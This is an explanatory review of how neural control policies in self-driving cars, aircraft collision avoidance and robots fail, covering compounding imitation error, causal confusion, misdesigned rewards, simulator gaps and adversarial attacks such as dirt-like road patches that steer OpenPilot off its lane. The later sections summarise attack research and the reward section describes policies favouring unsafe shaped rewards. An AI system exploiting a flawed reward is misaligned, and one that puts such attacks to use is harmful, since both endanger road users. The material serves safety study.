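# Safety failures of neural control policies in driving, aerospace and manufacturing

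## What is a neural control policy, and when has it failed?

A neural control policy is a neural network whose output commands a physical machine. The command might be a steering angle for a car, a turn advisory for an aircraft, a valve position in a chemical plant or a torque for a robot arm's joint. Conventional controllers follow equations and rules written by engineers, whereas a neural policy learns its behaviour from recorded examples or by trial and error. Researchers have applied such policies to driving, aerospace guidance and nuclear fusion. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, report that neural policies often outperform traditional control software but occasionally produce inappropriate commands that lead the machine to break its safety requirements.

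Some evidence about these failures comes from simulation, where crashes do no harm and researchers try to cause them. Some comes from cars and other machines in ordinary use that had a learned component. Some consists of accidents that newspapers, and occasionally research papers, attribute to AI, although nobody has shown that a neural policy acted at all. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary from control engineering.

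### The control loop

The plant is the physical system under control, whether that is a refinery or a car. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment: position, heading, speed, temperature. A policy seldom receives the state itself. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a gauge reading, which may omit part of the state or get it wrong. From the observation the network computes a command, and the command goes to an actuator, the motor or valve that actually moves something. The plant responds, the state changes, and the next observation reflects what the last command did. This cycle is the closed loop. Shi and colleagues write one step of it as

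next state = state + f(state, command) × time step

where f, the dynamics of the plant, gives the rate at which each number in the state is changing. In their quadcopter example the state is two numbers, the tilt of the aircraft and the speed at which the tilt is changing. The program reads both, passes them to the network, sends the result to the motor and starts again.

Real control loops also contain a delay, so a command that suited the state the controller read can be wrong by the time it takes effect. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, model a controller that reads the state at the start of each period and issues a command that applies throughout the next period. In their aircraft example, the period is one second and the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they are flying head-on, the gap between them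 shrinks by 1,300 feet in one period, and a gap under 500 feet counts as a collision.

### Where the network sits

Many machines contain a neural network that never issues a command. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the modular design for self-driving cars as widespread in industry. In this design, separate modules handle sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. A neural network may identify vehicles and traffic lights, while conventional code decides how the car responds. Strictly speaking, that network is not a neural control policy, but its mistakes can still affect how the car drives. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads the planner to a wrong path and possibly a collision, even though every later module works as designed.

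Other networks make decisions but leave perception to another system. The quadcopter policy is one example, and a larger one comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu takes its previous advisory and six measured quantities (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, and the time until the two lose vertical separation) and picks one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The original design looked up the advisory in tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for older avionics. Clavière and colleagues study a replacement in which 45 small networks approximate the tables in about three megabytes. Inaccurate inputs can still lead such a policy to a bad decision, but an investigator can read those inputs.

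An end-to-end policy turns raw sensor data directly into driving or motion commands. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989. Its three-layer network took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser range image, and output the curvature of the turn to make. More recent designs add a little structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites one that takes an image, some measurements and a high-level instruction, and returns the driving action directly. According to Kapse, engineers struggle to locate the source of an error in an end-to-end policy because it has no intermediate result showing whether a pedestrian is present.

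Most neural control policies are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the difference between its commands and the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver. Nobody can record every situation a driver will meet, so the network always learns only part of the expert's behavior. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, mostly in simulation, and a reward function scores each state and command. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. This method needs no expert, but the designer has to include everything that matters in the reward, such as progress along the road and a penalty for collisions. Some designers train a policy by imitation first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

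### Specifications and the robustness value

A failure is hard to define as a wrong command because, for most networks, nobody can write down the correct output for every input. Usually there is only a set of examples, which doesn't specify the correct outputs for inputs that fall between them. Clavière and colleagues therefore place the safety requirement on the whole system, network and plant together.

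A specification states precisely what that system must always or never do. The simplest kind names an unsafe set, a collection of states that the plant must never enter. For the two aircraft, this set contains every state in which they are less than 500 feet apart. A violation is a run of the system that breaks the specification. Written rules for real vehicles are similar but have more exceptions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane for long stretches without driver input, requires the system to keep the vehicle in its lane and not to cross a lane marking unintentionally. It permits crossings for a lane change, an emergency manoeuvre, an access corridor for emergency vehicles, or an obstacle that partly blocks the lane.

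Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this sort on quantities that vary over time. A simple example is "always, the offset stays below the limit". *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses a definition in which "always" means that the condition must hold at every moment of a given interval, or at every moment from now on if no interval is given.

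The logic also supplies a number, the robustness value, which is positive for a run that satisfies the specification and negative for one that breaks it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately the distance by which one could shift the run before the verdict changed. For an "always" formula, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the rule as a minimum over time:

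robustness value = smallest value of (limit − offset) during the run

The score is the value at the worst moment of the run, so an hour of perfect driving before or after makes no difference. Two requirements joined by "and" take the lower of their two values. If one is in metres and the other in degrees, the quantity with the larger numbers can obscure the other. The sign still shows whether the run met the requirements, and the size can guide a search. Falsification looks for runs that push the value below zero, while formal verification tries to prove that no run within stated assumptions can get there.

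### A car in a lane

Take a car 1.8 m wide, measured across the outer edges of its tyres, in the centre of a straight lane 3.5 m wide. It has (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 m of margin on each side, and the specification is "always, the offset from the centre stays below 0.85 m". The car travels at 20 m/s and the policy issues ten commands a second. Two numbers are enough for the state: the offset, and the heading error, meaning the angle between the car and the road. If the command is simply a turn rate, the loop equation becomes

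next offset = offset + 20 × sin(heading error) × 0.1

next heading error = heading error + turn rate × 0.1

A real steering angle produces a turn rate that depends on speed and tyres, which the example ignores.

A car that starts in the centre, pointing 2 degrees to the right, moves sideways at 20 × sin 2°, or about 0.7 m/s. With no correction, its tyres reach the line after about 1.2 s, so any command that leaves the heading unchanged is wrong. If the policy issues five such commands over half a second and then turns the car back at 4 degrees per second, the car takes another half second to become parallel to the road. It drifts 0.35 m during the delay and 0.21 m while it straightens, for a largest offset of 0.56 m. If it holds its lane from there, the robustness value is 0.85 − 0.56 = +0.29 m, which means the policy has issued five wrong commands in a row without a violation.

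If the same correction begins after 1.2 s instead, the car is still about a centimetre inside its lane when it starts to turn, but it keeps moving sideways during the turn. The offset peaks at 1.05 m and the robustness value is −0.20 m. To stay in the lane, the policy had to begin turning within about 0.9 s. The command in force as the tyres cross the line is correct, so an investigator who examined only that command would find no fault with the policy.

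A violation can also occur without any conspicuous error. Suppose the car again starts centred and straight, but every command turns it 0.2 degrees per second too far to the right. Each command adds 0.02 degrees to the heading error, far too little to notice, but these errors add up, and so do the sideways movements they cause. After 50 commands, or five seconds, the car points 1 degree off the road and its offset is just under 0.86 m, which puts it over the line. This calculation shows only that such a run is possible. It requires errors in the same direction and a policy that fails to react to the growing offset. Random errors to both sides would partly cancel, and a policy that responded properly to the car's position would steer back long before the line.

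The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets a test similar to the example for emergency lane-keeping, a driver-assistance function that corrects a car when its driver drifts out of the lane by accident. The test speed is 72 km/h (20 m/s), and the lane markings must be at least 3.5 m apart. The car drifts towards a solid line at 0.2 and then 0.5 m/s, somewhat slower than in the example, and passes unless its tyre goes more than 0.3 m beyond the inner side of the marking. Under that limit, the run that scored −0.20 m against the line itself scores +0.10 m, so the same commands violate one specification and satisfy the other. The United Nations rule instead measures to the outer edge of the marking. A specification therefore has to state which edge counts, and how far past it the car may go, before "the car left its lane" can be judged a violation.

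### Three questions for a real accident

A simulated run comes with a complete record of observations, commands and states. Accidents rarely do, and the reports that reach the public often leave out what the controller was. Three questions sort them:

1. Was a learned component in the path to the actuator?
2. Did it produce the harmful command, or the error behind that command?
3. What specification did the result break?

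The second question has two parts because, in modular designs, conventional code may issue the fatal command based on a network's perception error. It also needs its own evidence, since a crash involving a car with a neural policy may have been caused by a human at the wheel, a brake failure or another driver.

Researchers do not always check whether a neural policy was responsible for the accidents they cite. Shi and colleagues write that catastrophic accidents have occurred multiple times in systems that employ neural policies, naming Tesla Autopilot and Waymo Driver, and that certain neural policies in aerospace and manufacturing have also behaved unsafely. Their six references for these statements are all news articles. One, from Quartz, is about the accident risk of people who rode in a Tesla in 2023, but the risk for a make of car does not show whether a person or software was driving.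 Another, from The Verge, reports two crashes and 18 "minor contact events" over a million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, but these counts do not show which party was at fault.

A third article, from TechCrunch, reports that a Waymo car killed a dog in an accident that the headline calls "unavoidable" (quotation marks in the original). The third question decides this case. The United Nations rule forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It covers a different kind of system, but under a specification with that wording, a collision that nobody could have prevented is not a violation, however bad the outcome. Whether the Waymo car violated such a specification would depend on whether it could have stopped.

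The references for aerospace and manufacturing are weaker still. Shi and colleagues cite a Mashable article whose headline blames the Boeing crashes on "aggressive and riskier AI", and a Daily Telegraph story about an industrial robot in South Korea that crushed a man to death after mistaking him for a box of vegetables. Neither headline establishes that a neural network helped control the machine. The robot could have made its mistake because of a trained network, a conventional vision program or a simple presence sensor, and a newspaper might describe all three in the same words. Until someone finds out which it was, the death is evidence about the danger of industrial robots but can't be counted as a failure of a neural policy.

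## How does training leave wrong commands in a policy?

A policy can score well throughout training and in validation and still contain commands that later make the closed loop violate its specification. Imitation learning trains the policy to reduce its average difference from the expert's commands, called the loss, while reinforcement learning trains it to increase the average total reward of a run. Engineers usually also compute a validation loss on recordings kept out of training.

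### Compounding error

A policy's command affects its next observation, unlike a photo classifier's label, which has no effect on the next photograph. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that because of this feedback, small errors can add up to a total that grows with the square of the length of the task.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose that in each state the expert visits, the policy has a probability ε of choosing a different command from the expert. A run lasts T steps, and every step that goes badly costs 1. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). The mistake takes the plant into a state that the expert never visited, so the training data has no example of what to do there. In the worst case every later command is wrong too, and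 the mistake costs all the remaining steps, T − t + 1. Adding up over every possible t gives

expected cost = sum of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≤ ε × T²

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten commands a second, the bound is 100 lost steps. The sum itself is about 48, because the policy has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake during the run and loses about half the run on average when it does. If each mistake lost only its own step, the expected loss would be ε × T = 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task would double that loss but quadruple the bound.

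The gap between 0.1 and 100 comes from assuming that the policy never recovers. If it always returned to familiar states within ten steps, each mistake would account for at most ten wrong commands, and the expected total would be about 1. The car that steered back into its lane after five wrong commands recovered like this. But a policy needs examples of recovery to learn it, and good drivers provide few because they rarely drift.

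Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a way to collect those examples, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a loop in which the policy controls the system, the expert labels each state the policy reached with the right command, and training starts again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the data includes the states that follow the policy's mistakes. If the policy now disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it reaches, it disagrees ε × T times per run on average, which is 0.1 in the example.

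This linear growth has two qualifications. The same ε may be harder to reach because the new collection of states is more varied. Counting disagreements also doesn't measure damage, since one wrong command beside a cliff counts only once even though no later correction can help. For this reason, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that DAgger cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case.

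DAgger can still help a lot when recovery is possible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested it in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, where karts can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the program learned to choose a steering value five times a second from a small version of the game image. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap per round, and its policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. The learner was a simple linear formula rather than a neural network, so compounding error is not specific to neural networks.

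In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the imitating program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

Using DAgger on a real road would mean letting an unfinished policy get into dangerous situations so that someone could label them. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, instead disturbed the steering of an automated expert in simulation, for between half a second and two seconds at a time. They trained the policy only on the expert's corrections and discarded the drift that the disturbances caused. This method covers only the disturbances that the designers thought to add, which may differ from the policy's own mistakes.

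The counting argument treats each command as either right or wrong, but a steering angle is almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a system with commands of this kind and proves that the expected gap between two paths grows by a factor of at least 17/16 at every step until it reaches a cap. Without the cap, a gap would grow more than 400-fold in 100 steps. The system is built to exhibit this growth, so the proof doesn't establish that cars or robots behave the same way.

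Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies for simulated robot arms on a continuous supply of fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. On two tasks, policies that chose one command at a time failed almost completely. Policies did far better with action chunking, which means choosing several commands at once, in this case 25, and carrying them all out before taking another observation.

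Compounding error seems to be one cause of the failures, since a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Another is that a demonstrator's next action depends on a plan that the current state does not reveal. Park and Levine also trained a policy that issued a new command at every step, based on a state up to nine steps old. It performed well, though not as well as chunking, despite making as many decisions as the failing policies. When they changed the demonstrations so that the demonstrator made a fresh plan at every step, the gap between single commands and chunks narrowed but did not close.

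Chunking creates its own safety risk. At the 50 commands a second used in these tests, 25 commands take half a second. A car at 20 m/s would travel ten metres in that time without reacting to anything new.

Park and Levine describe their combination of chunking and flow matching, which generates commands from random noise, as standard in large robot systems. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, may therefore share these problems. But the policies in the experiment read exact positions from the simulator, so it didn't directly test such a model.

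### Causal confusion

A policy can also copy the expert accurately in training by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the light is much easier to detect in the image, so a network can reach a low loss by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so this policy never starts braking.

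The training loss might be low even if a policy has learned to brake only when the brake indicator light is already on. A minute of driving at ten commands a second contains 600 commands. If the driver brakes once, for three seconds, to avoid a pedestrian, the policy gets two commands wrong: the first of the braking period, when the light is still off, and the first after it, when the light is still on. The policy matches the driver on 99.7% of commands, but when it drives the car itself, it never starts braking and hits the pedestrian.

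de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to what the policy could observe. Their tasks included a simulated hopping robot and Atari video games, where they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. All the policies reached almost no validation error. The ones with the extra information nevertheless needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had the lower validation loss and the worse score. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a paper from 2020, calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem and describes it as widely prevalent.

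A record of the car's recent positions also reveals what the driver just did, so the same problem can occur without a symbol printed on the road. De Haan and colleagues report another group's results from training two driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy with access to past positions predicted held-out driving better, but the one without them drove almost twice as far and had about half as many interventions and collisions. The collision counts varied so much that the difference in collisions is uncertain on its own.

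Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car stopped at a red light stays stopped in nearly every recorded frame, so low speed strongly predicts not accelerating. The trained policy stops and then doesn't start again, even after the reason for stopping has gone. They call this the inertia problem, and it accounted for a larger share of failed episodes as they added training data.

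The effect was clearest in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic. A policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of episodes, but one trained on 100 hours completed only 55%. The share of episodes that timed out, including those in which the car never restarted, rose from 4% to 42%. In the training town with regular traffic, the extra data helped slightly. A stationary car violates a specification that requires it to reach its destination, though it may satisfy one that forbids collisions.

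To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues instead of the speed reading. This improved the success rate, though some cars still failed to restart. de Haan and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by training one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. To find the subset that worked, they either ran the different versions or asked an expert about the states on which the versions disagreed. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by changing the system's starting state. They tested this on balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm, two small control problems that are much simpler than driving in traffic.

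Newer methods still show the main symptom. Park and Levine gave some of their policies the preceding 24 states, and those policies fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. Memorising a small dataset cannot explain this, because the supply of data was effectively unlimited. The policies may have copied the previous action, or the extra inputs may have made them more likely to meet unfamiliar combinations of inputs. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

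### Misdesigned rewards

In reinforcement learning, an unsafe command may be exactly the one that earns the most reward. Shi and colleagues write the total reward of a run as

total reward = sum over all steps i of γ^i × reward(state, command)

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy issues ten commands a second. A penalty for a collision 30 seconds ahead then counts for only about 5% of its full size.

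The size of the penalty matters even without discounting. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision, a car that crashes every 200 km gains a net 100 points per crash, while a parked car earns nothing. The break-even point is one collision every 100 km. Moving it to one every million kilometres would require a penalty of a million points. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding such break-even points and comparing them with a level of risk that people accept.

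Their paper applies eight checks to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. For ten of these publications, they tried to establish every detail of the reward, usually by writing to the researchers. Most of the rewards failed the first three checks, and on some tests every reward failed. The second check is whether the reward ranks two drives the same way people do when people clearly agree on which is better, and the third concerns indifference points.

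The first check is for unsafe reward shaping. Shaping adds reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, because a reward that arrives only at the destination gives the policy little to learn from. Knox and colleagues confidently identified shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for passing other vehicles, and one rewarded steering straight at all times. Another penalised lane changes, even those made to move away from an erratic driver or a pedestrian.

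Shaping often speeds up learning, so the designer may not notice that the highest-scoring policy now drives worse. Some forms of shaping are proven to leave the set of best policies unchanged, and Knox and colleagues recommend those. They also advise researchers to report the true reward separately from any shaping.

These checks evaluate only the reward, so a failed check does not prove that a policy trained with that reward drove dangerously. The policy may never discover the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. The survey is from 2021, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research pays too little attention to reward design, and it warns that badly defined rewards may compromise safety. It adds that the objectives engineers write for modular driving systems have the same limitations. Large robot models are less exposed to flawed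 rewards for now because, as Park and Levine note, their developers rely mainly on imitation. They become more exposed when developers use reinforcement learning to refine an imitated policy.

### Average error and worst-case error

The losses and rewards above are all averages, whereas a safety specification depends on the worst moment of a run. Suppose a policy's steering is wrong by 0.1 degrees on average over 10,000 commands. Adding 30 degrees of error to one command raises that average by only 0.003 degrees. Correcting that command would therefore improve the training objective very little, even if the command steers the car into a wall.

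A validation set has the same weakness, and may not contain the dangerous situation at all. Codevilla and colleagues used two hours of driving for validation, which would have about a 2% chance of including a situation that arises once in 100 hours. They describe real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of complex reactions to rare events, and warn that the common behaviours can dominate training. Their own policies reacted better to car models and colours that appeared more often in the data.

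Large errors can also occur at decision boundaries, where a small change in the state should produce a very different command. For example, drivers might pass an obstacle in the middle of the road by steering 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. Under a common loss, the average squared error, always steering left scores 200, because it is off by 0 degrees in half the cases and 20 degrees in the other half. Steering straight is always off by 10 degrees and scores only 100. Training on this loss therefore pushes the policy to steer into the obstacle. Policies that sample their commands from a learned distribution, as flow matching allows, can represent both choices, but they can still pick the wrong one near a boundary. A network that chooses between turn advisories for aircraft has the same problem.

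Two policies with almost the same loss can behave very differently. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of a driving policy, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. One copy had more collisions with other vehicles, while the other stopped too often and ran out of time. Across 12 training runs, they estimate that the seed could change the success rate by up to 42% on tasks with traffic.

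Park and Levine found that this does not disappear with unlimited data. They gave several policies the same information but multiplied some of the inputs by different constants. The training and validation losses were almost indistinguishable, yet the success rates differed substantially. Each policy's error in the states it reached while controlling the arm predicted success better than the losses did. To measure this error, they had the scripted demonstrator produce a new plan in each of those states, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a human expert.

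Engineers can end training too early if they stop when the validation loss begins to rise. They often use this rule because a rising loss normally indicates that a network is memorising its examples. On two of Park and Levine's tasks, the policy succeeded much less often at that point than at the end of training. Park and Levine suggest that a policy that closely follows a memorised demonstration may stay nearer to familiar states, but they leave a proper test of this to later work.

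More examples didn't reliably help either. On two tasks, Park and Levine's policies did slightly worse when trained on the larger of two datasets from the same source. Codevilla and colleagues had blamed a lack of diversity in their data for a larger decline with more examples. That may well explain much of their decline, but Park and Levine's result shows that a smaller one can occur without that problem.

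### The gap between simulator and plant

A policy trained in a simulator learns commands that suit the simulated dynamics. If the simulator's function f in the loop equation differs from the real plant's, those commands can be wrong for the plant even when training has worked perfectly.

A policy trained with simulated brakes that are stronger than the real ones can brake too late. Suppose the simulated brakes slow a car by 8 m/s every second. From 20 m/s, the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. A policy that brakes fully 30 m before an obstacle stops with 5 m to spare, so its specification, "the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero", has a robustness value of +5 m. If the real brakes slow the car by only 5 m/s every second, the stopping distance is 40 m and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Further observations don't help once braking starts, because the brakes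 are already fully on. One documented case of this kind of mismatch is a highway controller trained with stronger brakes than its specification assumed.

Reinforcement learning can make such a mismatch more dangerous. If the reward favours progress, training pushes the policy to brake as late as the simulated brakes allow, which removes the margin that might have absorbed the difference. Averaging over more simulated runs cannot reveal an error in the simulator, because the error affects every run in the same direction. Engineers can instead train with a range of braking strengths. A policy that can't infer the current braking strength must then brake early enough for the weakest brakes, which slows its driving.

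Codevilla and colleagues tested only in simulation and in 2019 called the transfer of policies to real roads an open problem. Park and Levine's robot tasks are also simulated. The ordinary and GPU versions of their simulator use the same physical rules but don't produce exactly the same numbers.

Simulated demonstrators can also be unrealistic. According to Park and Levine, the scripted demonstrators in earlier benchmarks often push commands to their limits or spread them too evenly, whereas human movements are smoother and depend more on what came before. The gap between policies that choose single commands and those that choose action chunks is often smaller with scripted data than with human demonstrations. An engineer who relied on one of those benchmarks could conclude that choosing one command at a time works, and see the policy fail only after training it on recordings of people.

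## What makes a policy issue wrong commands once it is running?

A policy that did well in its tests can still issue wrong commands in use. The camera image may be unlike anything in training, or someone may have tampered with the scene. A sensible command may also arrive too late or exceed what the motors can do.

### Unfamiliar and degraded inputs

A neural network produces an output for any image, even a black frame, because it has no built-in way to reject an input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the results to the next layer. If the output is a single steering angle, the angle doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar to the image.

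Some networks output probabilities, which can also mislead. Suppose a network scores three commands (left, straight and right) and converts the scores with the usual softmax formula:

probability of a command = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all commands

The formula only compares the available commands with one another. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give "left" a probability of 79%. If an unfamiliar image doubles the scores to 4, 0 and 0, the probability rises to 96%, although the image provides no better evidence for turning left.

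Many driving planners work in a similar way. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes four recent ones that start from a fixed list of candidate paths, score each path using the camera images and return the highest-scoring one. One path always scores highest, and these planners don't then check whether it is safe.

Even a small, constant input error can make a policy issue wrong commands. The car in the earlier example has 0.85 m of margin on each side and travels at 20 m/s. If a knock has turned its camera by 1 degree, a policy that steers until the road looks straight will hold the car at 1 degree to the road. The car then drifts sideways at 0.35 m/s and crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds. If the policy also aims the car 2 degrees back towards the centre for every metre of offset, the car settles half a metre off centre and stays in its lane, but has only 0.35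 m of margin left on that side for any further error.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured how degraded camera images affect two end-to-end driving policies, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Each policy drove a 1,130 m route through a town with dense traffic while its other sensors kept working. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

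Blur on every image cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and raised its average distance from the lane centre from 0.23 m to 1.47 m. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5, and it averaged more than 5 m from the centre. When blur affected only every eleventh image, or about two a second, Transfuser stayed as close to the lane centre as it did with clean images but scored 36, the score that two collisions with other vehicles would produce.

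Other distortions had erratic effects. Transfuser scored 13 with mild coloured stripes on every fourth image, but 100 with stronger stripes at the same interval. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important. A few chance collisions could also explain such differences, because all the results come from one route. The blur imitated sound waves disturbing a camera's stabiliser, and the experiment included no fog or glare. The results therefore show that both policies depended heavily on sharp images, but not how often bad weather would make them crash.

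### Deliberate manipulation

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) found that deliberate alterations to images were an order of magnitude more effective than random noise against policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported that policies for four Atari games were all vulnerable to altered images, although two of the three training algorithms seemed to produce more resistant policies.

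*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who knows exactly how a car's software works but can change only the road surface, by laying a patch that looks like ordinary dirt. This attacker doesn't have to break into the car, as someone editing its camera images would. The target was the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source, modular driver-assistance system in which a neural network finds the lane lines and conventional code works out the steering.

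The researchers digitally added the patch to 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives. An attack counted as successful if it would make the car leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time drivers take to react to a hazard. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

They then tested parts of the attack on real equipment. With a printed patch on a 1:12 scale model of a road, an OpenPilot camera unit commanded 24.5 degrees of steering to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. They also tested a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, but they fed the false lane positions directly into its software and never drove a full-size car over a physical patch. The Camry hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of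 the ten without it.

The Camry's other safety functions didn't prevent the collisions. Its lane-departure warning relied on the same lane detector, so the attack affected it too. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

An attacker may not need to alter any object. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained simulated humanoid robots to beat others just by moving their own bodies. The policy under attack stayed fixed, and the attacker could watch its actions but not inspect its network. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. Its odd postures on the ground made the runner's policy choose bad actions.

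To check this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the games, but won 99% against the adversarial one. The adversary had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

Strange behaviour alone was usually not enough to make a policy fail. Blockers that moved at random or lay still must also have been unfamiliar to the runner, yet they won less than 1% of the games. Strange behaviour was not enough in a sumo game either, but such opponents won 30% to 50% of the games in a penalty shootout. Further training against an adversary protected a policy from that adversary, but the researchers could then train a new adversary that beat the retrained policy.

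In these games, one side gains when the other loses. Gleave and colleagues point out that in driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, because road users depend on one another's cooperation. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested end-to-end driving policies on 500 recorded traffic segments, altered so that surrounding cars cut in, braked suddenly or forced their way into a merge. The policies performed notably worse against these hostile cars. In one case, an end-to-end system called UniAD planned an evasive path and still collided. These results don't show how many of the collisions a competent driver could have prevented, which matters if a specification excuses unavoidable ones.

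Bouzidi and colleagues attacked the four path-choosing planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The attacker knew the planner's network and could change each pixel of the front camera image by up to about 3% of its range, which is nearly invisible. These changes caused the planners to give unsafe paths the highest score, and collision rates rose from 1–11% to 26–51%.

The purpose of the change mattered more than its size. The attack designed to cause unsafe driving raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, to 38%, while an attack within the same size limit, designed only to disrupt the network's internal representation of the scene, left the rate at 1%.

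Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated a patch on a nearby vehicle, using one pattern for every scene. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but another planner's rate rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. NAVSIM scores each plan without showing the planner its consequences, so these rates are for single plans rather than whole drives. The results may not carry over to vision-language-action models, which, unlike these planners, take written instructions.

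### Do physical attacks work outside controlled conditions?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Sato and colleagues describe another attack, in which researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put white stickers on a road without lane lines and a Tesla on Autopilot followed the stickers as a lane.

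The strongest counterevidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether published attacks could hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models without knowledge of the cars' software. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar systems. Some attacks nevertheless worked every time on particular functions, including one whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

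Part of the explanation is that once a car's system detects a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed every time the system could detect it. If the system has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the attack defeats each one with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden with a probability of only 0.9^20, or 12%. Keeping detections also helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there. If each of the 20 chances gives a false detection with a probability of 10%, the system records the false sign with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Real camera frames resemble one another and aren't independent, so the true effect may be smaller.

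After accounting for the memory, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network. But a sign stays in place, while a lane-keeping system needs a new estimate for every stretch of road, so the sign results don't settle how well a road patch would work.

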